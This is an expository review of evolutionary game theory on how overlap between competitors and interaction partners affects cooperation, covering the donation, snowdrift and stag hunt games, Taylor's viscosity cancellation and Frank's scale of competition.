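# Who competes with whom: how overlap between competitors and interaction partners affects the evolution of cooperation

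## What does it mean to compete with the individuals one helps?

In evolutionary biology, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. For example, some bacteria release molecules that gather iron for every cell nearby, and worker ants rear their mother's young instead of their own. Such behaviour usually disadvantages the helper in some way, and an individual that takes the benefit without helping should, other things equal, leave more offspring than one that helps. Biologists have several explanations for why cooperation still persists: helpers may favour relatives, deal repeatedly with the same partners, build a reputation, or live where they meet only a few others.

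Those explanations mostly concern who receives the help, rather than who loses when the recipient does well. Food, nest sites and places in the next generation are limited, so one individual's gain is usually another's loss. If the helper is the one that loses, helping partly harms the helper. The question is how much this matters, and whether cooperation evolves more easily when individuals help one set of others and compete with a different set.

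The definition of cooperation above comes from *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007). Its clause about selection excludes accidental benefits. An elephant's dung feeds dung beetles, for example, but elephants don't produce dung because it feeds beetles. *Social semantics* classifies social behaviours by how they affect the number of offspring the actor and the recipient have over their lifetimes. Altruism lowers the actor's number and raises the recipient's, selfishness does the reverse, mutual benefit raises both, and spite lowers both. Altruism is the hard one to explain by selection, and it is the one that the simplest model of cooperation describes.

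### The donation game

That model is the donation game. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector does nothing. The payoffs to the player named on the left are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates the game with two men, each of whom produces a blood factor that the other lacks. Both are better off if both donate than if neither does, but each does best by receiving blood and giving none. Whatever the partner does, defecting yields c more than cooperating: b instead of b − c against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −c against a defector.

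Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else. If 80 per cent of the population cooperate, a cooperator can expect 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 and a defector 2.4. If only 10 per cent cooperate, the figures are −0.7 and 0.3. The gap is 1 in both cases (very slightly more in a finite population, where a cooperator cannot receive its own help). Defectors therefore leave more offspring whatever the proportion of cooperators, and cooperators die out, even though individuals get 2 each when everyone cooperates and 0 when everyone defects.

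The result depends on how players mix. Suppose instead that cooperators meet another cooperator with probability p and defectors meet a cooperator with a lower probability q, which biologists call assortment. A cooperator then expects bp − c and a defector bq, so cooperators do better whenever (p − q)b is greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, p has to exceed q by more than a third. Assortment can arise in many ways, and players who remember their partners' past behaviour can produce something similar by helping only those who helped them, but the players considered here always cooperate or always defect.

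But this arithmetic compares the average cooperator with the average defector, which is valid only if everyone competes with everyone.

### Partners, competitors and offspring

Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, describe evolution in such models as a two-stage process. First, all individuals play the game with some others, and their payoffs determine their fitness, meaning their prospects of reproducing or surviving. Individuals then compete, and those with higher fitness are more likely to succeed. Success means that an individual's offspring take another's place in a biological population, or that others copy its strategy in a cultural one. In this scheme, individuals need not compete with those they have just played.

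An interaction partner is an individual whose payoff changes with what the focal individual does in the game. A competitor is an individual whose expected reproduction or survival falls when the focal individual's success rises. The everyday word "neighbour" tends to cover both, as well as individuals who live where the focal individual's offspring settle.

A row of annual plants shows how an individual's competitors can differ from its interaction partners. The example is adapted from one about plants on a grid in Taylor's *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment* (1992). Plants A, B and C stand side by side. Each sheds seed on its own site and the sites next to it, and one seedling per site survives to the next year. Suppose A takes up less water than it could, and B grows larger as a result. B is then A's interaction partner. A's seeds land on A's site and on B's, and on B's site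 they meet seeds from both B and C. A therefore competes with C, which it hasn't helped, as well as with B. If wind scattered every seed over the whole meadow, B would still be A's interaction partner, but A would compete with every plant in the meadow and only very slightly with B.

B's extra seeds must displace another plant's seeds, because the number of sites does not grow. Grafen and Archetti (2008) start their theory from this constraint in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*. They argue that in a population of constant size, losses to other individuals must balance any benefit, and that the crucial question is who bears those losses. Similarly, a cost to one individual creates gains for others. An animal that dies helping a neighbour to breed leaves a vacancy, and the individuals whose young can reach it gain. These may not be the same individuals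 that lose out to the neighbour's larger brood.

The scale of competition is how widely those losses spread. It is local if they fall on close neighbours and global if they fall on the whole population. *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion* (Frank 2009) defines the scale of competition, s, in a population divided into groups as the probability that an individual ultimately competes only against members of its own group; with probability 1 − s, it competes against the broader population. Evolution depends on success relative to whichever set of competitors applies. Doubling the harvest of everyone in a group can therefore greatly increase the group's share of the future population without changing any member's share of the group's descendants.

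Frank works this out for groups that live off a common resource, such as a pasture that heavy use degrades. Each individual sets its restraint somewhere between 0 (grab everything) and 1 (grab nothing). With r for the correlation between an individual's behaviour and its group's, the level of restraint from which no individual gains by deviating is

r(1 − s) / (1 − rs).

If r = 1/2 and all competition is global (s = 0), the formula gives a restraint of 1/2. Restraint falls to 1/3 when half of the competition is local, and to 0 when all of it is. The individuals in the group are equally similar to one another in all three cases, and restraint falls only because their success is measured more against each other.

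Embryos that share a womb are close to the extreme in which all competition is local. Platt and Bever, in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation* (2009), take this example from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who noted that such siblings share a fixed supply of resources from their mother. An embryo that takes less can only leave more for another, so cooperation between them is unlikely to evolve, however closely related they are.

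### One act of help, counted twice

The effect is easiest to see in a single encounter. Let b = 3 and c = 1 again, and let a cooperator meet a defector. The cooperator loses 1 and gets nothing in return, so it ends with −1, while the defector ends with 3.

If the two then compete for a single place, the cooperator is 4 behind, because it gave up 1 and raised its rival by 3. In general, the deficit is b + c, so a more valuable gift puts the giver further behind.

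If the cooperator and the defector each compete with a stranger who has earned 0, the cooperator is only 1 behind its competitor. The defector's 3 now puts the defector's own competitor at a disadvantage, and that stranger may be a cooperator or a defector. In a large mixed population, cooperators receive as much help as defectors do, so receiving help favours neither strategy, and cooperators still lose because only they bear the cost of helping. Separating competitors from partners removes a penalty from helping, but cooperators do better than defectors only if their help also reaches other cooperators more often than it would by chance.

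When two cooperators help each other, both end on 2. If they compete only with each other, they tie, just as they would if neither had helped. If they compete with strangers on 0, each leads by 2.

How much a payoff gap matters depends on how much the game contributes to fitness. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), write fitness as 1 − w + wP, where P is the payoff and w the intensity of selection. Weak selection is the limit in which w is very small. They study it because many things besides the game affect an individual's reproduction. It also often makes the mathematics tractable. With w = 0.01, the cooperator in the example has a fitness of 0.98, the defector 1.02 and a stranger 0.99. If the chance of winning a place is proportional to fitness, the cooperator wins it against the defector 49 per cent of the time and against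 the stranger about 49.75 per cent of the time. These chances are one percentage point and about a quarter of a point below even odds, so the four-to-one ratio between the payoff gaps survives. Differences this small can decide the course of evolution when they recur over many generations.

### Relatives, spite and graphs

The best-known source of assortment is kinship. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, introduced inclusive fitness, a measure that counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own reproduction. Under Hamilton's rule, which follows from this measure, selection favours a costly act of help when rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the recipient to the actor. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the rule predicts cooperation in the donation game when b exceeds 2c, as *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian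 populations* points out. A benefit of 3 for a cost of 1 is therefore enough between full siblings, but not between half-siblings, for whom r is 1/4.

Relatedness measures how much more likely another individual is to carry the actor's gene than a random member of the population is. *Sperm Sociality* illustrates this with a gene that has two equally common variants. Two strangers carry the same variant half the time by chance. Sisters do so three quarters of the time, which is halfway from chance to certainty, so their relatedness is 1/2. The chance level is the gene's frequency in a reference population, so relatedness depends on which population is chosen. If an individual competes only with its siblings, helping one of them is no better than helping a random competitor, and relatedness measured against those competitors is zero.

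Animals can help their relatives without recognising them. If offspring settle near their birthplace, a pattern called limited dispersal, indiscriminate help to neighbours goes largely to relatives. But limited dispersal also keeps those relatives competing for the same places. Taylor distinguishes genetic closeness, which encourages altruism, from competitive closeness, which discourages it, and finds that their effects cancel exactly in the simplest uniform habitat.

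Local competition can do more than remove the reward for helping. Gardner and West, in *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004), argue that it favours spite, behaviour that costs the actor and harms the recipient. The numbers of the donation game show why when the signs change. An individual that pays 1 to take 3 from another ends 2 ahead if the victim is its only competitor, and 1 behind if it competes with a stranger. (Whether the first case deserves the name is partly a matter of bookkeeping. If the harm wins the actor a place and so more offspring over its lifetime, West and colleagues' definitions make it selfishness.)

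Much of the mathematical work replaces groups and families with a graph, a network of points connected by lines. Each point holds one individual, and its degree, k, is the number of neighbours it has. In the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues, a cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours and gains b for each of the i neighbours who cooperate, so its payoff is bi − ck. The lines determine both who plays with whom and whose offspring can replace whom. Who competes with whom depends on the lines and also on whether a death or a birth comes first.

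In a finite population, a harmful strategy can spread by chance and a useful one can die out, so theorists work with probabilities. The fixation probability of cooperation is the chance that the descendants of one cooperator, placed at random among defectors, take over the population. If the game had no effect on fitness, each of the N individuals would have the same chance of founding the eventual population, so this probability would be 1/N, or 1 per cent in a population of 100. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2026) uses the customary test, under which selection favours cooperation if its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. In the donation game, a population's critical benefit-to-cost ratio is the value of b/c above which this happens. A lower critical ratio means that cooperation evolves more easily.

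### The claim

Hauert and Miękisz compare mixed and structured populations and conclude that, in general, what matters is the scale of competition, and more specifically the overlap between an individual's competitors and the individuals it plays with. They write that "the more disjoint the two sets are, the better for cooperators."

In Frank's groups, individuals who compete locally compete with their partners, so more local competition means more overlap between competitors and partners. On a graph, competition can be local without this overlap. If the neighbours of a dead individual compete for its place, competition is as local as it could be, yet those neighbours may have no links among themselves and may never have played one another. Overlap is therefore a better candidate than scale for a general rule. It also explains the single encounter above, where changing only the identity of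 the competitor reduced the helper's deficit from 4 to 1.

This claim is a generalisation from particular models, not a theorem. In the encounter, everything else stayed the same. In a real population, whatever reduces the overlap between competitors and partners may also separate relatives or change how often cooperators meet, and either could cancel the benefit to cooperators. The following sections test the claim against exact results for mixed populations, families and graphs, and against experiments on bacteria, wasps and people. A population in which less overlap did not help cooperators, or harmed them, would be evidence against it.

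## What does a cooperator lose by helping a competitor?

When one cooperator met one defector, the cooperator's deficit was 1 if it competed with a stranger and 4 if it competed with its partner. Individuals in a population usually play several others before they compete, so the encounter with the competitor contributes only part of their payoff. Hauert and Miękisz calculate the effect of this encounter in a very large population without kinship or clustering, so neither can affect the result.

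### The assumption behind the replicator equation

Theorists usually describe such a population with the replicator equation, under which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average and declines if it earns less. With x for the proportion of cooperators and only two strategies, the equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff).

In the donation game, the payoff difference is always −c, so cooperators dwindle to nothing.

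The equation also describes individuals who copy one another. According to *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024), the proof of this for infinite populations greatly encouraged the use of evolutionary game theory to study social behaviour. In the version that Hauert and Miękisz use, two random individuals compare payoffs, and one adopts the other's strategy with a probability that rises in proportion to how much higher the other's payoff is. Copying changes the share of cooperators only when a cooperator is paired with a defector, and x(1 − x) reflects how often this happens. The last factor in the equation is the payoff difference within those pairs.

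That difference equals the gap between the average cooperator and the average defector only if the two haven't played each other. If they have, neither has a random set of partners, because the cooperator has played at least one defector and the defector at least one cooperator. In an infinite mixed population, two random individuals have almost certainly never played each other, so the replicator equation is correct there. But the assumption is easy to overlook, because average payoffs don't depend on the number of random partners, k, so k drops out of the equation.

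### The penalty

Suppose instead that competitors always play each other. Each individual then has k partners, of whom one is its competitor and the other k − 1 are random. When a cooperator competes with a defector, their average payoffs per game are:

- cooperator: (k − 1)bx/k − c
- defector: (k − 1)bx/k + b/k

The cooperator and the competing defector receive the same help from their random partners. The cooperator loses c in every game, and the defector gets an extra b from the cooperator in one game out of k. The cooperator's average disadvantage per game therefore grows from c to c + b/k.

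With b = 3, c = 1 and four partners, a cooperator's payoff disadvantage against a defector grows from 1 to 1.75 when the competitor is a partner instead of a stranger. With one partner it is 4, as in the single encounter, because only the payoff difference within the pair counts. Cooperators die out in this game even when they compete with strangers, so competing with partners only speeds up their decline. Their share of the population falls from 80 to 10 per cent in 3.6 units of time if competitors are strangers, in 2.0 if the competitor is one of four partners, and in 0.9 if it is the only partner.

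The penalty has two parts. The defector gets more help from the cooperator than it would expect from a random partner, and the cooperator gets less from the defector. If 80 per cent of the population cooperate, a random partner would give either of them 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 on average. The defector gets 3 instead, which adds 0.15 to the gap once averaged over four games, and the cooperator gets 0, which adds 0.6. If only 10 per cent cooperate, the two amounts are 0.675 and 0.075. They always add up to b/k, but where cooperators are common, most of the penalty comes from the help that the cooperator misses by meeting a defector.

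The condition for assortment, (p − q)b > c, gives the same result. When a cooperator competes with a defector, the cooperator's chance p of meeting a cooperator is 1/k lower than the defector's chance q. Interacting with one's competitor is therefore a form of negative assortment, and the left-hand side becomes −b/k.

The penalty is proportional to the overlap. If competitors have played each other half the time, the penalty is half as large, and the disadvantage with four partners is 1.375. This fits the claim that cooperators do better when their competitors and partners overlap less. But the disadvantage never falls below c, so cooperators in the donation game still need some source of assortment.

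### Small populations and small groups

In a finite mixed population where everyone plays everyone else, every competitor is also a partner, and k is N − 1. Miękisz gives the average payoffs for this case in *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players*. In the donation game, a defector's average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by c + b/(N − 1). With b = 3 and c = 1, the difference is 1.75 in a population of 5 and about 1.03 in a population of 100. The cooperator's extra disadvantage, b/(N − 1), arises because it cannot receive its own help, while the defector it competes with can.

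A large population doesn't remove the penalty if competition takes place in small groups. Hilbe (2011), in *Local Replicator Dynamics*, modelled an infinite population that repeatedly divides into random groups of N. Members play everyone in their group, one of them may then copy another member, and the groups form anew. In the donation game, cooperators' disadvantage is again c + b/(N − 1), though evolution is slightly slower because players can pick themselves as models. A strategy can spread in these groups either by earning more or by making other members earn less, but the benefit of the latter vanishes as groups grow. People are in a similar position when an experimenter pays them by their rank within a group.

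Small groups also harm players who cooperate conditionally. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies its partner's last move. In very large groups, it can resist defectors if the chance of another round exceeds c/b, which is 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. If the chance is 2/3, by Hilbe's formula, tit for tat resists defectors in groups of four or more, but not in groups of two or three. In a group of two, it can never resist them, however long the game lasts, because it loses the first round to a defector, ties every later one, and has no other partners with whom to make up the loss.

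### The snowdrift game

In some games, cooperators persist in a mixed population without any assortment, and playing one's competitor can then change the outcome as well as the speed. The snowdrift game is one. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or stay in the car. Clearing the road is worth b to each of them and costs c in work, which they split if both shovel. In the usual version, b is greater than c. With b = 13 and c = 6, the payoffs to the driver named on the left are:

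| | Other driver shovels | Other driver stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Shovels | 10 | 7 |
| Stays in the car | 13 | 0 |

A driver does best to stay in the car if the other driver shovels, and to shovel if the other doesn't. The rarer strategy therefore does better, so the two coexist. If a fraction x of drivers shovel, shovellers average 7 + 3x and the others 13x, which are equal when 70 per cent shovel. In general, the equilibrium fraction of shovellers is 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c) is the cost each driver bears when both shovel, divided by each driver's net gain. In this example, r is 3/10.

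Now let each driver's competitor be one of its four partners. A shoveller competing with a non-shoveller gets 7 from that encounter, and the non-shoveller gets 13. The two are level overall when 50 per cent of the population shovel. Hauert and Miękisz's general formula for the equilibrium is

1 − r(k + 1)/(k − 1),

which gives 0.5 for r = 0.3 and k = 4. Cooperation disappears when r exceeds (k − 1)/(k + 1), or 0.6 with four partners. A lone shoveller among non-shovellers shows why. It collects b − c from each of its k partners, while its competitor collects b from the shoveller and nothing from anyone else. The shoveller is ahead only if k(b − c) exceeds b. With four partners, the cost of clearing the road must therefore be less than three quarters of the benefit.

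At the new equilibrium, shovellers earn 8.5 on average and non-shovellers earn 6.5, yet shovellers don't become more common. These averages include encounters between two shovellers and between two non-shovellers, but when a shoveller competes with a non-shoveller, each has earned 8.125.

Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, had already found an equivalent formula while studying spite. They gave a weight α to the payoff from playing the competitor and 1 − α to the average payoff against the population, so α = 1/k corresponds to having one's competitor among k partners. They used the hawk–dove game, which is equivalent to the snowdrift game. Two doves share a resource, a hawk takes it from a dove, and two hawks fight over it, which lowers their combined payoff. In simulated populations of 1,000, the number of hawks settled at 667 with α = 0, at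 815 with α = 0.1 (ten partners) and at 1,000 with α = 0.2 (five partners). Above 667 hawks, the average hawk earns less than the average dove, but hawks still spread because they reduce their competitors' payoffs more than their own.

### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, the best choice is to do what the other player does. Two hunters who cooperate catch a stag, worth 1 to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, and one who hunts hare gets *a*, which is less than 1, whatever the other does. If a proportion *x* of the population hunts stag, stag hunters average *x* and hare hunters average *a*, so stag hunting spreads when *x* is greater than *a* and dies out when it is less.

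If the competitor is one of the k partners, the share of stag hunters needed for stag hunting to spread rises from a, the value of a hare, to ak/(k − 1). With four partners and a hare worth 0.6, this threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so a population in which 70 per cent hunt stag would lose cooperation instead of reaching full cooperation. If a hare is worth 3/4 or more, the threshold is at least 1, so stag hunting can't spread from any mixture.

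In the stag hunt, however, the cooperator doesn't help its competitor, since a hare hunter gets the same payoff, *a*, from any partner. The stag hunter falls behind only because it spends one of its *k* hunts with a partner who won't hunt stag. Hauert and Miękisz's advice to avoid interactions with competitors still holds, but "helping a competitor" describes the harm better in the donation and snowdrift games.

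With only one partner, the uncooperative strategy takes over in all three games. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto (2021), in *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*, studied populations in which people imitate the person they have just played if that person did better. They call a strategy supreme if it always earns more than an opponent who plays something else, and they proved that a supreme strategy takes over as long as somebody plays it at the start. Defecting is supreme in the donation and hawk–dove games, and hunting hare is supreme in the stag hunt. A strategy can be supreme even if it reduces its user's payoff against every opponent, provided it reduces the opponent's payoff by more.

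When an individual's only partner is also its only competitor, cooperation can't benefit from assortment, the tendency of like to meet like, on which it usually depends. Two cooperators who compare payoffs find them equal, so neither changes strategy. Imitation occurs only in mixed pairs, where the cooperator always earns less and copies the defector. More assortment makes mixed pairs rarer, which only slows the disappearance of cooperators.

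### Reshuffling the population

The results above assume that each individual receives the average payoff for its circumstances. With few partners, payoffs also depend on chance, and Hauert and Miękisz tested their results in random-matching models that include this variation. At each step, the model places everyone at random on a graph with k neighbours each, all individuals play their neighbours, and one of them compares its payoff with a random neighbour's. Competitors therefore always play each other, but the reshuffling at each step prevents cooperators from forming clusters. In an infinite population, the equilibria are the ones given above for competitors who play each other. If individuals instead compare themselves with someone from the whole population, the equilibria are again 1 − r and a.

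For finite populations, they asked which states are stochastically stable. A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a non-vanishing share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare. In this version, individuals copy anyone who has done better, however small the difference, except when they make a mistake, and occasionally they switch strategy at random. The results for four partners are:

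| Game | Competitor is one of the partners | Competitor comes from the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | All hunt stag if a < 1/4; all hunt hare if a > 1/2; both states stable in between | In simulations, nearly all time with everyone hunting stag if a < 1/2, and hare if a > 1/2 |
| Snowdrift | All defect if r > 3/5; a mixture below that | In simulations, a mixture for every r between 0 and 1 |

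Separating competitors from partners helped cooperators in both games, but the stag-hunt result depends on how large the population is and how rare mistakes are. Formally, the conditions for stability are the same in both columns. When a is between 1/4 and 1/2, the route from all hare to all stag requires a coincidence of partners with a probability of order 1/N², and the way back requires one of order 1/N³. In a large population, the way back is so much rarer that stag hunting prevails in practice. (For the snowdrift game with separate competitors, Hauert and Miękisz contradict themselves about whether universal defection is formally stable, but their simulations are clear.)

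Miękisz found a similar problem in an earlier model, where everyone plays one random partner per round and the strategy with the higher average payoff spreads. In a large population of fixed size, everyone ends up playing the strategy that is best for all if mistakes become rare enough. But if the mistake rate stays fixed while the population grows, and individuals change strategy one at a time, most end up playing the safer alternative. Hauert and Miękisz call the limit of no mistakes "fickle" and doubt its relevance to modelling. The equilibria for infinite populations are therefore better evidence than this limit that separation helps cooperators.

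### Does space harm cooperation?

These equilibria also bear on a disagreement about populations whose members stay in one place. Hauert and Doebeli (2004) reported in *Nature* that spatial structure can reduce cooperation in the snowdrift game, which was surprising because it was known to help cooperators in the donation game. In their commentary *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, Taylor and Day (2004) wrote that cooperators might be worse off than if they had formed partnerships at random.

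In the model, individuals occupy squares on a grid, and neighbours both play each other and compete for squares. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) reported that the proportion of cooperators exceeded 1 − r only when the cost of cooperating was very low. The proportion was below 1 − r at moderate costs, and cooperators died out at high costs. According to Hauert's online tutorial EvoLudo, the result held for different grid shapes and whether individuals updated together or one at a time.

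Doebeli and Hauert attributed the loss to the shape of the clusters. In the donation game, cooperators form compact blocks, where they mostly meet one another. In the snowdrift game, a player does better by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so cooperators grow in thin branches with defectors on both sides. They also suggested that competition among relatives might outweigh the benefits of living among them in this game, but left that for later work.

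Hauert and Miękisz point out that the grid differs in two ways from the mixed population behind 1 − r. Individuals on the grid have lasting neighbours, and they compete with individuals they have played. Comparing the grid with a mixed population in which competitors play each other isolates the effect of lasting neighbourhoods. The equilibrium in that mixed population is 1 − r(k + 1)/(k − 1). In simulations with 10,000 individuals and four neighbours each, the grid had more cooperators than this at every cost where the two differed. By this comparison, space helps cooperators in the snowdrift game, as it does in the donation game. They explain the difference between death-birth and birth-death updating on graphs in the same way.

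The thin branches therefore can't be the main reason the proportion of cooperators falls below 1 − r, because the reshuffled population has no branches and even fewer cooperators. The branches' shape may still matter somewhat. When Hauert and Miękisz replaced the grid with random links, leaving everyone with four neighbours, the proportion of cooperators moved closer to 1 − r.

Both baselines are valid, but for different questions. If individuals on a grid began to move about freely, both their partners and their competitors would become strangers, and 1 − r would be the right prediction. The 2004 result therefore still holds for mixing, which should increase cooperation unless r is very small. It doesn't show that clustering harms cooperators. Shaking up a colony of bacteria would likewise separate clusters and bring in new competitors at the same time, so we couldn't tell from a change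 in cooperation alone which of the two had caused it.

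## Why does living among relatives not by itself favour altruism?

Cooperators in a mixed population lose even if they never compete with their partners, because they help other cooperators no more often than chance. Limited dispersal seems to solve this problem, since it surrounds helpers with relatives. In 1964 Hamilton proposed that limited dispersal, which he called viscosity, favours altruism. Kanwal and Gardner (2022) point out in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* that viscosity could explain altruism across the tree of life, including in microorganisms.

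Taylor quotes Hamilton's own doubts. Hamilton wrote in 1964 that an altruistic gene will spread more slowly if the population consists of batches of a standard size, each with a standard share of the available reproduction. In 1971 he went further, calling a population "rather hostile to altruism" if it has no long-range migration and its thriving areas have no room to expand. Alan Grafen added in the 1980s that selection can favour altruism only to the extent that a group of altruists exports its extra offspring to places where they compete with less related individuals. These remarks did not establish how much of altruism's advantage local competition removes.

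Two papers from 1992 suggested that local competition cancels the entire advantage altruists get from living among relatives. David Sloan Wilson, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin simulated females on a grid who helped their neighbours and whose offspring settled nearby. At every dispersal rate they tried, selection on the altruistic gene was the same as in a fully mixed population, and altruism was favoured only if the altruist's own share of the benefit exceeded what she lost by helping. Patches of altruists were productive, but they couldn't send their offspring far, and nearby selfish types invaded them easily. Wilson brought the problem to Taylor, whose *Altruism in viscous populations* (1992) proved the same result for a population divided into groups.

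### Where the extra offspring go

The proof uses an island model, in which the population consists of infinitely many groups of N adults. The adults help one another, produce many offspring and die. Each offspring then leaves with probability d for a distant group where it has no relatives, and otherwise stays at home. The natives and immigrants in each group then compete for its N breeding places. Selection is weak, and in the simplest case reproduction is asexual, so offspring are genetically identical to their mother.

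Taylor let altruists share in the benefit they provide. The argument is easier to follow for the donation game, where the actor pays c and another adult in its group gains b, both measured in offspring. Inclusive fitness adds up all the offspring gained and lost because of the act, each weighted by its relatedness to the actor. Let r be the actor's relatedness to another adult in its group, and R its average relatedness to the offspring born there, including its own. A fraction 1/N of those offspring are the actor's, with a relatedness of 1, and the rest have a relatedness of r, so

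R = 1/N + r(N − 1)/N.

The actor's loss of offspring contributes −c and the partner's gain contributes rb. Together they leave the group with b − c more offspring than before, and since the number of breeding places is fixed, an equal number of other offspring must go without one. A fraction 1 − d of the extra offspring stay at home. There, a fraction 1 − d of the competitors they displace are also natives, whose average relatedness to the actor is R. All the others they displace, at home or elsewhere, are unrelated to the actor. Selection therefore favours helping if

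−c + rb − (1 − d)²R(b − c) > 0.

But r also depends on dispersal. Two adults in a group can be related only if both were born there, which has a probability of (1 − d)². If they were, they are two random offspring of the previous generation's group, and their average relatedness is R. Once relatedness has settled to a constant value over the generations, then,

r = (1 − d)²R.

Substituting this into the condition gives

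−c + rb − r(b − c) = −c(1 − r).

The result no longer contains the benefit b. Because r is below 1 as long as some offspring disperse, the result is negative for any positive cost, so helping is not worthwhile however large the benefit.

The partner is related to the actor by r, but the partner's extra offspring displace others that are also related to the actor by r on average. The gain and loss to relatives therefore cancel, leaving only the actor's loss of c offspring. That loss is slightly reduced because the forgone offspring leave room for others, who are also related to the actor by r on average.

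In groups of five where a fifth of offspring disperse, N = 5 and d = 0.2. Then (1 − d)² is 0.64, R is about 0.41 and r is about 0.26, roughly the relatedness of half-siblings. If the losses were spread across the whole population, selection would favour helping whenever b/c exceeded 1/r, or about 3.8. For b = 5 and c = 1, the partner's gain would be worth 1.31 to the actor, for a net gain of 0.31. Local competition subtracts 1.05 from this, which leaves −0.74. If b were 50, the partner's gain would be worth 13.11, and subtracting c and the 12.85 lost to competition would again leave −0.74.

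Changing the dispersal rate doesn't rescue altruism either. For groups of five, the figures are:

| Dispersal rate, d | Relatedness, r | (1 − d)² | b/c needed if competition were global | Net effect of helping when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 2.2 | −0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 3.8 | −0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 16 | −0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no ratio suffices | −1 |

As dispersal (d) rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of competition between natives of the same group falls by more than two thirds, yet helping never becomes worthwhile, and its net effect gets worse. This is a counterexample to the simplest reading of Hauert and Miękisz's claim that cooperators do better the less their competitors and partners overlap. More dispersal separates individuals from their relatives as well as from the competitors they grew up with. The claim can hold here only if relatedness stays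 the same while the overlap shrinks.

### If the actor shares in the benefit

Often a helper can't exclude itself from the benefit. A bacterium that releases iron-gathering molecules can take up some of the iron, for example. In Taylor's own version, each act provides a total benefit b, which all N adults in the group share equally, including the actor. The second term of the condition is then Rb instead of rb, and the sum becomes

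(1 − r)(b/N − c).

Helping is therefore favoured when b/N is greater than c. In groups of five, b must be more than five times c, whatever the dispersal rate. The effects on the other four members cancel as before, so only the actor's share of the benefit and its cost matter. The condition is the same as it would be if the group's members were unrelated.

Sexual reproduction doesn't change this condition. Taylor derived it for diploid species, in which both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, and for species such as bees and wasps, in which males have only one. Kanwal and Gardner found that it also holds if some dispersers die on the way. Such deaths leave fewer immigrants in each group, so the adults are more closely related, but their offspring compete more with one another. These two effects cancel exactly. Prigent and Mullon, in *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*,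 use a single number for the value of neighbours' gains after subtracting the effects of competition. This number is zero if offspring disperse at the same rate however many of their neighbours cooperate.

Behaviour that meets this condition can be mutually beneficial if one counts offspring at birth but altruistic if one counts only those that go on to breed. Suppose that b = 6 and c = 1 in groups of five with d = 0.2. The actor gives up 1 offspring and gets back 1.2, so it produces 0.2 more. But the group has 5 extra offspring in all, and these displace 3.2 natives, of which a fifth, or 0.64, are the actor's. The actor therefore ends up with 0.44 fewer offspring that breed. Each of the other four adults gains 1.2 and loses 0.64, a net gain of 0.56. Weighted by their relatedness of 0.26, these four gains are worth 0.59 to the actor, which is more than the 0.44 it loses.

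Whitlock (2011) therefore argues that even in Taylor's model, the benefits of altruism depend on relatedness and not just on direct benefits. He also considers an exact cancellation unlikely in nature. The cancellation fails if a group's effective size is smaller than its number of adults, which happens when some adults leave far more offspring than others. Altruism can then evolve, and does so more easily in more viscous populations. This limits how widely the result applies, but the derivation is still correct for the population it describes.

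The cancellation also occurs without discrete groups. Taylor's companion paper on uniform habitats covers asexual individuals living at regularly spaced sites, with any dispersal pattern that is the same everywhere. If all sites are equally good and the habitat can't hold more individuals, an adult's effect on how many offspring other adults produce doesn't change its inclusive fitness, however closely related they are. Long-distance migration doesn't help, because it reduces competition between the actor's and the partner's offspring but also makes neighbours less related, and the two effects cancel. The same analysis works on graphs, for which Grafen and Archetti give formulae for calculating relatedness from dispersal and vice versa.

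### The scale of competition as a separate number

In the island model, (1 − d)² measures how local competition is. One can replace it with a free parameter, a, which runs from 0 if all competition is global to 1 if all of it is local. The condition for helping another member of the group becomes

−c + rb − aR(b − c) > 0.

Frank (1998), in *Foundations of Social Evolution*, introduced such a parameter by dividing each individual's reproduction by the intensity of the competition it faces. That intensity is a weighted average, with weight a on reproduction in the neighbourhood and 1 − a on reproduction in the whole population. (In Frank's later formula for restraint on a shared pasture, s plays the same part.) Altruism then increases if

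r[b − a(b − c)] − c > 0.

When a is 0, this is Hamilton's rule. When a is 1, only rc − c is left, so altruism can't spread however large the benefit is.

Frank's condition contains only one coefficient of relatedness, since the average behaviour of the whole neighbourhood determines both how much help an individual gets and how much local competition it faces. In the island model, that average includes the actor, so the coefficient to use is R. With N = 5, R = 0.41 and r = 0.26, the value that b/c must exceed is:

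| Scale of competition, a | Benefit goes to another member | Whole group shares the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.64 | no ratio suffices | 5 |

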